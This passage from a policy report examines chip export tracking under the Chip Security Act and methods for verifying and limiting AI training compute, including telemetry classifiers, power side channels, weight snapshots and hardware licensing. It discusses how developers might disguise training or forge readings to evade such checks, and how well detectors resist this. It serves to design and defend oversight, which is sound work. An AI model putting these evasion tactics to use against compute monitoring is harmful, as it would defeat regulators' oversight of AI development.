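The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the takeover came after Nvidia's legal team contacted the Commerce agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Singapore is also investigating.

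On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The listing is an administrative decision, not a court finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it will cooperate with the US authorities.

Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. If it did, its count shows where the chips were at the time but not where they went later. In April 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. That is enough power for roughly 43,000 H100s, including cooling and other overheads. Any chips Megaspeed owned there would have had to move, and an up-to-date registry would record their new location.

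### The Chip Security Act

Congress has responded with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

Huizenga then offered a revised version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill, which almost always becomes law. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo or to another country the department names.

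The department could carry out the law without timed signals, because it could instead accept periodic inspections, company attestations or another method in which it has significant confidence. An attestation would have to come from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization the department considers reliable. The company would also have to show that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal. Under a July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025), only American companies and their subsidiaries could have provided attestations.

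The 2026 text also lets the department record each exported chip's location and current user, and require sellers and others to provide that information. This would be the legal basis for a chip registry. The department could require companies to report when a check fails, after allowing them a reasonable time to repair the fault.

The registry would have two large gaps as a tool for checking training compute. The text does not direct the department to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States, where a developer could train a model above the California or New York threshold. The security mechanism requirement applies when a chip is exported or transferred, so it might not cover chips already installed abroad, although the department could still verify their location.

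The text doesn't direct the department to require new hardware or a kill switch. The department could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage to foreign chipmakers, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

The Senate's version of the defense bill included the act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month after reports that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded.

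On 4 December 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to put the act in the final defense package. People familiar with the negotiations told her the text had changed little. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on the package. If the act becomes law in December with Huizenga's deadlines, the Commerce Department will have to propose rules by about September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year.

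### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to track some chips itself, using software it announced in December 2025. In a May blog post, Nvidia (2026) presented the software as a way to monitor and optimize large groups of chips in real time. The customer installs a program that sends data on each chip's location, health, power use and activity to an online dashboard run by Nvidia. The software estimates location partly from network delays, and it can't switch a chip off.

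At first, customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to be a meaningful anti-smuggling control, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia later required it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg.

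On 30 November 2026, Nvidia went further and said it would require the software for some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States. The data would support Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia would visit customers after delivery. The company said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data center chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about as many as xAI put in a single cluster in 2024.

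The new condition should make it harder for a cloud company to move a large number of chips unnoticed. But it is Nvidia's own policy, which Nvidia can change, and it doesn't cover every buyer. A smuggler who buys through a reseller may never have to accept it, and it doesn't apply to chips made by Nvidia's competitors.

### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

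Foster gives a different account of what Nvidia told him. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it would work.

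Other evidence supports him on the basic technology. Researchers have built a simple tracking prototype for the H100, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its software can tell which country a chip is in. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google's parent company used something similar to track its own AI chips. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

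The association's objection is stronger if "untested" means untested against smugglers. Google has no reason to deceive itself about where its chips are, and Nvidia's early users installed the software voluntarily. A company hiding chips will try to steal keys, falsify replies or stay offline, and no public trial has shown how well the system resists these tactics at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the act, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large projects because a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. But a method that works for one chip might be easy to repeat for the rest.

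### Security and cost

Some foreign buyers may not want chips that report their location. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and remotely disabled, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking as part of their concern (Fortune, 2025). In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI said that allies were already worried about the security and privacy of American technology, and that a version of the bill mentioning "workload verification methods" would make this worse. That phrase does not appear in Huizenga's June 2026 text.

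A timed signal needs to reveal only a chip's identity and a delay. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily each chip is used, and a customer might reasonably object to sending that to its supplier. A government that wanted only to prevent smuggling could require the signal without the other data.

Chip companies also say that mandatory tracking would discourage exports and send sales to Chinese competitors. The direct cost of timed signals looks small, at several million dollars a year across the industry. Lost sales could cost much more, depending on whether buyers have a good alternative to American chips and how much they mind being tracked.

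Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department set different requirements for different regions and companies. An established American cloud company in Germany might only need to certify its inventory, while a new reseller in Malaysia might have to accept signals and inspections. This would spare many low-risk buyers the stricter checks, but it would give smugglers a reason to buy through companies that face the lightest ones.

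## Checking how much training the chips have done

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days. It says it trained a model on 26,000 of them, using 8 × 10^25 operations, and ran finished models for customers on the other 74,000. The declared training total is below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, so those laws would not cover the model. An auditor has to test the claim without seeing the developer's code, data or weights.

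The claim would be false if the 26,000 chips had done more training than the developer says, or if some of the other 74,000 had been training the same model.

### Records the provider already has

The cloud company's bills show that the 26,000 chips ran for about 56 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to the declared 8 × 10^25 operations. At full speed, the chips could have performed 2 × 10^26. The developer would have crossed the threshold at just over 50 percent utilization, and 50 percent is the figure the European Commission assumes in its examples. With 8-bit arithmetic, the developer would have crossed it at just over 25 percent.

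Billing records are more useful for ruling out smaller customers. Reaching 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or 14 million in 8-bit, so a customer that has used fewer than 14 million can't have reached the threshold on those chips alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold.

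Providers also record power draw and network traffic. The servers for 26,000 busy H100s draw about 33 megawatts. If the meter showed an average of 10 megawatts, the chips would have been mostly idle, and a total above 10^26 operations would be very unlikely. A high reading is harder to interpret, because chips also draw a lot of power when they do other work, such as climate simulation or financial modeling.

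Network traffic can show how many chips worked together. Chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so their traffic has a regular pattern. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists this pattern, the number of chips, and steady use near peak speed as possible signs of a very large training run. If the developer had declared only 26,000 chips but the provider saw 40,000 exchanging data in this pattern, the developer would have to explain the difference.

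None of this needs new hardware, but the records are independent only if the developer rents its chips. Even then, a developer could divide a run among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Providers would have to share their records to notice the split.

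### Telling training from inference

The developer says it used 74,000 chips for inference. If one in ten of them had secretly worked on the same model at 40 percent utilization, the total would have passed 10^26.

Inference needs only the forward pass, while training adds a backward pass and an update of the weights, so a chip's power draw follows a different pattern during training than during inference.

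Ansari cites earlier software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but as of April 2026 he had found no systematic tests against operators who disguised their work. Several researchers have since run such tests.

#### Readings from the chip

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200. Their data came from 1,404 runs, including 867 training runs. They had disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

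They used these runs to build a classifier, a program that sorts work into training and everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, missing about 1 percent of the training and wrongly flagging about 3 percent of the other work as training.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented disguises and then improved the classifier to catch them. The most realistic test used kinds of disguise that were new to the classifier. The classifier caught 95.2 percent of these on average, or 92.2 percent when they included disguises designed with knowledge of its inner workings. It caught only 43 to 87 percent of the disguises designed with that knowledge.

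Detection was better for jobs spread over several chips, at 99.6 percent or more, and these results are more relevant to training thresholds. But the largest of these jobs used eight chips, and a run of 10^26 operations needs thousands.

A 3 percent false-alarm rate would also be a problem at this scale. If all 74,000 chips were running only inference, one 30-second reading from each would wrongly flag about 2,300 of them. The auditor could repeat the readings and look for large groups of chips flagged together, since large models aren't trained on a few scattered chips.

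The larger weakness is that the readings pass through software on the machine. A cloud customer can't easily change them, because the provider controls that software, but an operator that trains its own models could forge them or replay old readings from a legitimate job. Rahman and Tajdari propose having the chip sign the readings and protect them from tampering, and having the hardware confirm that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Their accuracy figures hold against a dishonest operator only if these protections work.

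#### Measuring from outside

An auditor can measure a chip's power draw directly instead of relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the weights.

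They then tried four ways of making training look like inference, testing the classifier on each after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed a light form of fine-tuning into a lot of inference, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent.

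The fourth disguise is probably less of a threat to a compute threshold than its detection rate suggests. Light fine-tuning changes only a small share of a model's weights, so it would be a poor way to hide the main training of a large model. The four disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to finish the same training.

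Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and the auditor would need access to the inside of the data center. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) builds on their work with software that learns what the declared workload looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything that doesn't resemble it. The auditor then doesn't need examples of every way to disguise training, but an honest operator would have to declare any change to its workload before making it.

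A single meter on a building's power supply would be much less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in a whole facility's power draw. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together, then less while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking a drifting signal.

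In their simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. This hid the training in up to 73 percent of the recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs.

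In small experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. If the same increase applied to large models, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations and no disguise would take between 1.9 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26 operations.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real data center's meter. Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger a detection. In the simulations, one job took nine-tenths of the power used for AI work, so a secret run on a tenth of the 74,000 chips would be much harder to detect. The auditor would need separate meters for smaller groups of chips, and would have to keep the declared training run off those meters.

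These tests detect whether chips are training, but not how many operations they perform. They still help to limit the total. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the developer's 100,000 chips could have performed 7.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the auditor can establish that 74,000 of them ran only inference, the maximum for training falls to 2 × 10^26. To lower it further, the auditor needs evidence about the training run itself.

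### Snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes getting that evidence from the model's weights. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) Training changes the weights continually, so a copy taken during a run can serve as a fingerprint of the training up to that point. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random times, the chip's built-in software, called firmware, briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores this snapshot. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot, and stores it where the owner can't change it.
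2. The developer keeps a training transcript of each run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the developer used it, and complete copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random from a list of all the developer's chips. The inspector checks their serial numbers, looks for physical tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must supply the transcript of the run that produced the snapshot.
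5. The inspector selects a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Starting from the earlier one, the inspector repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the later one. It won't match exactly, because of small random differences in how the hardware calculates.

If the transcript is genuine, the inspector can calculate the training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For example, training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens would take the declared 8 × 10^25 operations.

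Under Shavit's proposal, the developer would not have to reveal its data and weights to the inspector for the last two steps. At first, it would hand over only hashes of the transcript. Later, it would load the real files onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector's tests would run there, and the inspector would learn only the results.

Other parts of the design make it harder to cheat. The snapshots come at random times because otherwise the developer could swap in false weights just before each one. The developer must also start every run from random weights that the inspector can reproduce. Without this rule, the developer could split a run of 10^26 operations into several smaller ones, each starting where the last one stopped, and declare them as separate models.

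#### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the inspector wants a 90 percent chance of catching a secret run of 10^26 operations among the developer's 100,000 H100s, within 30 days of its end. Shavit counts only snapshots from the second half of the run, which covers 5 × 10^25 operations, because an early snapshot would show only a model that had not yet used much compute.

Shavit cautiously assumes that each H100 runs at its full speed of about 10^15 operations per second. A chip then performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, so the second half of the run needs about 19,300 chips, or 19.3 percent of the total. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that it takes at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^−3, or about 95 percent.

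A randomly chosen chip therefore has an 18.3 percent chance of holding an incriminating snapshot. Checking 12 chips every 30 days is enough, because the chance that none of them holds one is 0.817^12, or about 9 percent.

The number of chips to check rises quickly for smaller runs. To catch a secret run at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, the inspector would have to check about 125 chips every 30 days. If the developer trained with 8-bit arithmetic, both numbers would roughly double, because the same training would take half the chips. But real utilization is well below 100 percent, so the developer would need more chips than Shavit assumes and would be easier to catch. Spreading the run over more months on fewer chips would hardly help the developer, because the inspector would return every month.

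All this assumes a complete inventory, since the developer could do the secret training on chips missing from the inspector's list.

#### What is missing

Shavit presents the scheme as a high-level design that isn't ready to use. Chips would need firmware that takes the snapshots and that the owner can't replace. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

The firmware would also have to find the weights in the chip's memory, and different programs store them in different places. Chips that do other scientific work might hold no weights at all. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from snapshots and encourage owners to reduce the number of exempt chips over time. An exempt chip could still train a model, so the auditor would need another way to check it.

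The hardest problem is proving that a transcript is genuine. A developer that wanted to hide a large run might make a false transcript that ends with the right weights, and might be willing to use a lot of compute to do it. Shavit suggests that the developer record a hash of its settings and data before training. The developer could not yet know which weights the snapshots would capture, so it could not prepare a false history to match them.

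### Testing a transcript more cheaply

Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspector can repeat only a small part. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes less compute and can cover every checkpoint. A model predicts data it has just trained on slightly better than similar data it has not trained on, and the test relies on this difference. The difference is largest immediately after the model trains on the data and then fades.

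The inspector takes a checkpoint and a small sample of the data the developer says it used just before saving that checkpoint. If the model does no better on this sample than on data the developer held back from training, the checkpoint probably didn't come from the declared training.

Choi and colleagues also require the developer to shuffle the training data in an order determined by a hash of the entire dataset. Changing even one item would produce a completely different order, so the developer couldn't easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

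They tested these methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They found the same effect in published checkpoints of other models with up to 1 billion parameters, and it was stronger in the larger ones. Using a 1 percent sample of the data, the tests added about 1.3 percent to the training compute.

For the declared 8 × 10^25 operations, that would be about 10^24, which 1,000 H100s could do in a month at 40 percent utilization. But the declared run is about 12 million times larger than the GPT-2 run, so the test's accuracy at that size is uncertain.

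#### Hiding extra training

To get from 8 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 with the same model, the developer would have to train on 25 percent more data than it declared. The test that takes little compute can't find this extra data, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for. Repeating part of the training can reveal it, because the hidden data would have changed the weights.

Choi and colleagues tried this by secretly adding data between two checkpoints. Repeating that segment revealed the addition, whether it was 50 percent more of the same kind of text or 5 percent more of a different kind. If the developer spread its hidden data over the whole run, the inspector would therefore have a good chance of noticing it by repeating almost any segment. If the developer put all the data into a few segments, the weights would change unusually far there, so the inspector would know which segments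 to check.

The developer could hide that change by leaving out an equal amount of declared data. But then the total amount of training would not rise, so this would not help the developer cross a compute threshold.

The tests can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This matters a lot if the inspector is looking for a small set of forbidden documents, but much less if the inspector is checking a total that would have to be wrong by a quarter. Choi and colleagues warn that developers might defeat the tests by combining several tricks or by misreporting settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights.

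#### Reinforcement learning

The tests don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. The model produces the data during training, so the developer can't set the data or its order in advance.

This gap matters more now that developers use much more reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer says that 2 × 10^25 of its 8 × 10^25 operations were reinforcement learning. The inspector could test the transcript only for the other 6 × 10^25. If the reinforcement learning had really taken more than 4 × 10^25 operations, the total would be above 10^26.

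The tests also require the inspector to have the training data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest the same remedy as Shavit, an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* repeated both limitations in 2024 and listed proving that a developer did not use a particular dataset as a related unsolved problem. In April 2026, Ansari still classed proofs of training as needing research.

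### Signed measurements from the chip

A chip could also report its own activity. Aidan O'Gara and colleagues call this compute accounting in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A meter inside the chip would count clock cycles or measure activity in another way. In what engineers call attestation, the chip would sign the count with its secret key, as in a location check. The auditor could then confirm that the count came from that chip and had not been changed since.

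A chip's clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, so a signed count of clock cycles would not show how much of the time the chip spent computing. It would give the auditor much the same upper limit as the cloud company's bills, but would be harder to falsify.

A meter that counts arithmetic operations would be more useful. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. But Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, and they can be read through firmware that was not designed to resist a dishonest owner.

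Even an accurate count might not match the legal total. The European Commission lets providers leave out repeated calculations, so the chips could record almost 1.1 × 10^26 operations when the provider has correctly declared 8 × 10^25. The auditor would also have to know which operations belonged to which model.

#### Which chips took part

Signed reports from 26,000 chips don't show whether other chips were also used in the training run. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want the auditor to be able to verify which chips were connected during the run. One option is for chips to encrypt the data they send each other, so that only chips with recognized identities can take part. The H100 can encrypt its connection to the server's ordinary processor, but it would probably need extra hardware to encrypt the faster direct links between AI chips.

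These links also matter for confidential computing, which protects a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The program runs in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that its training stayed below 10^26 operations without revealing anything else about the model.

The H100 has such an environment, which cloud companies can use to protect their customers' work. Ansari, relying on earlier work by Petrie and colleagues, says existing versions can't protect a job that runs on several AI chips. Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would support this, so the limitation may no longer apply to the newest chips. Even then, a large training run would need the protection to work across thousands of chips.

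#### Resisting the chip's owner

Cloud companies use these features to protect customers from one another and from outside attackers. An auditor needs them to work against the chip's owner, who can open it up. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around Intel's SGX, an earlier trusted execution environment, and the H100's features don't protect its operation from physical attack.

Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. A company trying to avoid a reporting duty would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which signed firmware can help prevent. A government laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. He would therefore aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, so inspectors can find the tampering later.

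Petrie and colleagues have proposed a stronger design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a sealed case. It would monitor the chip's instructions and data and count operations, with safeguards against double counting. If someone broke into the case, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and say that strong physical protection could take several years.

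### How close each method is to use

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" means the mechanism still needs engineering work but not a scientific breakthrough. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it. The table gives his rating for each method in this section and the method's state in late 2026.

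| Method | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's records | Currently deployable | In everyday commercial use |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable as a rough check; near-term for identifying AI work | Meters are in use; Kimpson and colleagues' training detector has worked in simulations |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it doesn't | Prototypes, tested on up to eight chips |
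| Snapshots and proofs of training | Requires R&D | Transcript tests have worked on small models; the snapshot firmware is a paper design |
| Trusted execution environments for checking AI work | Requires R&D | Commercial products protect cloud customers, but don't account for training compute |
| Secure meters on the chip | Requires R&D | Ordinary counters exist; secure versions are paper designs |
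| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Paper design |

The experiments published since April support the "near-term" rating for workload classification. Ansari also complained that no study had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues have since measured this, but only in simulations. The next useful test would be on a real cluster of several thousand chips, with one team hiding a training run and another trying to find it.

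Secure meters are much further away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started in January 2027, auditors could begin relying on these meters between mid-2032 and early 2035.

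## Enforcing a limit through the chip itself

By the time an auditor finds an undeclared training run, the developer may already have the model. A function in the chip could stop the run when it reaches a limit. Cloud companies can already stop a run by cutting off the customer, so a limit in the chip matters most when a developer owns its hardware or the cloud company won't cooperate.

The EU and US state thresholds place duties on developers but don't forbid anyone from training a larger model. A government that wanted chips to stop a training run at 10^26 operations would therefore need a new law. That law could let the run continue once a regulator confirmed that the developer had met its duties.

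Mistakes would also cost more. If a meter reads too high, an auditor can ask the developer about it, but a chip that acts on the same reading halts a lawful run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, idling 32,500 H100s would waste about $1.6 million of computing time a day.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works for a metered amount of use and then stops until it receives a new license. This license is a small digital file, not the government permit an exporter needs. The owner can load it by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

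Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, described the idea in January 2024 in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers described it the same month in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024). Petrie (2024) then worked out a simple version in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*.

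In Petrie's design, the chip stores its own ID, the number of the last license it used and the regulator's public key. The regulator keeps the matching private key and signs each license with it. A license contains a chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. The process has four steps:

1. When the chip starts up or its allowance runs out, it checks its memory for an unused license.
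2. It checks that the license has the right chip ID, a higher number than any license already used, and the regulator's signature.
3. If the license is valid, the chip records its number, so nobody can use it again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The chip works normally while a meter counts down. At zero it halts and returns to the first step. Without a valid license, it does no computation.

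In Kulp and colleagues' less drastic version, chips would drop to 1 percent of normal performance when a license expired, according to Ansari. A cluster that normally takes 90 days to perform 10^26 operations would then take about 25 years.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second, so this license would last a little over six days.

#### How long a license should last

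A regulator stops a chip by not renewing its license, so the length of each license determines how quickly the regulator can act. With three-month licenses, a developer could finish a 90-day run even if the regulator discovered it on the first day. With six-day licenses, the developer could complete only about 7 percent of the run before the chips stopped.

Short licenses make mistakes and outages more harmful. An owner of 100,000 chips would need more than 15,000 six-day licenses a day, and a failure in the regulator's system could halt the cluster. Petrie would let each chip store several licenses to prevent this. But an owner could stockpile them, so he would have the regulator ask for signed proof that the chips had used their old licenses before it issued more.

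The chip's memory may also rule out short licenses. The chip has to record used licenses in memory that the owner can't alter, and Petrie thinks an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of these bits to spare. If each license used up one bit and 100 were free, a chip on six-day licenses would run out of bits in less than two years.

#### Chips already sold

Petrie put the licensing check in firmware because Nvidia could then add it to chips already in use. According to public documents, the H100 runs only firmware with a valid signature and can block older versions. An owner therefore couldn't easily replace the firmware or go back to a version without the check.

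He estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and could start using it within a year. These are rough guesses, made without access to the chip's internal design. He expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years.

The owners of chips already sold would have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making it a condition of keeping the warranty or getting easier approval for future purchases. None of these measures would persuade a smuggler, so the regulator would still need an inventory of chips that had not received the update.

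### Licenses counted in operations

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and he wanted only to turn chips on or off, but they are poorly suited to enforcing a training threshold. To guarantee that a developer stays below 10^26 operations, the regulator has to assume that its chips run at full speed. For 16-bit arithmetic, it could allow about 28 million H100-hours. A developer with 40 percent utilization would use up that allowance after only 4 × 10^25 operations. If the regulator also had to account for 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the same developer using 16-bit would reach its limit at 2 × 10^25.

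A license that allowed each chip a fixed number of operations would avoid these assumptions, because the legal threshold is also a number of operations. For example, the regulator could divide 10^26 operations equally among 32,500 chips, giving each about 3.08 × 10^21. Together, the chips could not exceed the threshold, no matter how long they ran, which number format the developer used, or what utilization it achieved.

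*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reproduces Kulp and colleagues' list of what a chip could meter, including floating-point arithmetic, integer arithmetic, energy and data transfers. A license that covered both kinds of arithmetic would fit the wording of the American state laws. The chip would need an operation counter that its owner couldn't alter, which is harder to build than a secure clock counter.

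Even this license limits the total operations a company's chips perform, rather than the operations used to train any one model. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilization would use up 10^26 operations in 29 days, even if it only ran finished models for customers. It would then need another license. Before issuing one, the regulator would have to check that the company hadn't used the first for training, because a developer could use two licenses in a row to train one model.

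*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes licensing and caps on operations as part of a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. It acknowledges that the technology may not yet be mature enough.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

A licensing check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie later proposed spreading the check across the whole chip. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to work.

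Each block would store the regulator's public key in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. It would check licenses for itself and keep its own usage allowance. If the allowance ran out, the block would stop its piece of circuitry, causing errors that make the chip useless. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks to get a working chip.

Ansari reports that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. This figure is calculated from a circuit design rather than measured on a finished chip. Manufacturers could add the blocks only to new chips. Ansari also points out that the blocks would be exposed across the chip's surface, with no single barrier around them.

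A permanent key also has a disadvantage. If someone stole the regulator's private key, the regulator apparently couldn't make existing chips accept a new one.

### Fixed sets and bandwidth caps

A regulator could instead prevent chips from joining a cluster large enough for a big training run. In Kulp and colleagues' "fixed set" design, chips can exchange data at high speed only with others in their group, called a pod. Each chip is authorized in advance to connect to the others in its pod, and it stops working if it detects an unauthorized new chip or firmware change.

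*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes an adjustable version in which every chip has a cryptographic ID and a cap on how many other chips it can exchange data with. Each chip checks the others' IDs before communicating. Only a regulator or another trusted authority can approve a higher cap, and if the authority lowers the cap, the chips cut some of their connections.

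#### What the limit would do

According to Ansari, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on the idea of limiting chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second when they communicate outside their pod. The H100's fast links carry 900 gigabytes per second.

A rule that limits how fast pods can send data to each other would have to specify whether the limit applies to each pod or each chip. Suppose two pods are training a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each pod calculates adjustments to the weights, and the pods then combine their results. In 16-bit numbers, one set of adjustments takes up 810 gigabytes. If the limit applied to a whole pod, sending the set would take 13.5 minutes, while large training runs normally exchange such results every few seconds. If the limit applied to each chip, a pod of 256 chips could send it in about three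 seconds.

Limiting the size of a pod limits only how fast it can compute. A pod of 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would take eight years to perform 10^26 operations, but it could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 293 days. To keep any pod from reaching 10^26 within a year, even with 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, a regulator would have to limit pods to about 1,600 H100s.

#### Problems in practice

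Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a fixed set of chips would have to allow replacements without letting the owner add extra ones. Some scientific supercomputers also need fast links between many chips. Ansari found no study of which bandwidth limit would prevent the largest training runs without disrupting scientific computing.

An owner might need to tamper with only a few chips, which could then serve as bridges that carry combined results between pods. Developers are also learning to train with less communication, and have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

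Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative, the lowest of his four ratings. He rates limits imposed by other data center equipment as near-term. These could work with existing chips, but an owner who controlled that equipment might be able to replace it.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

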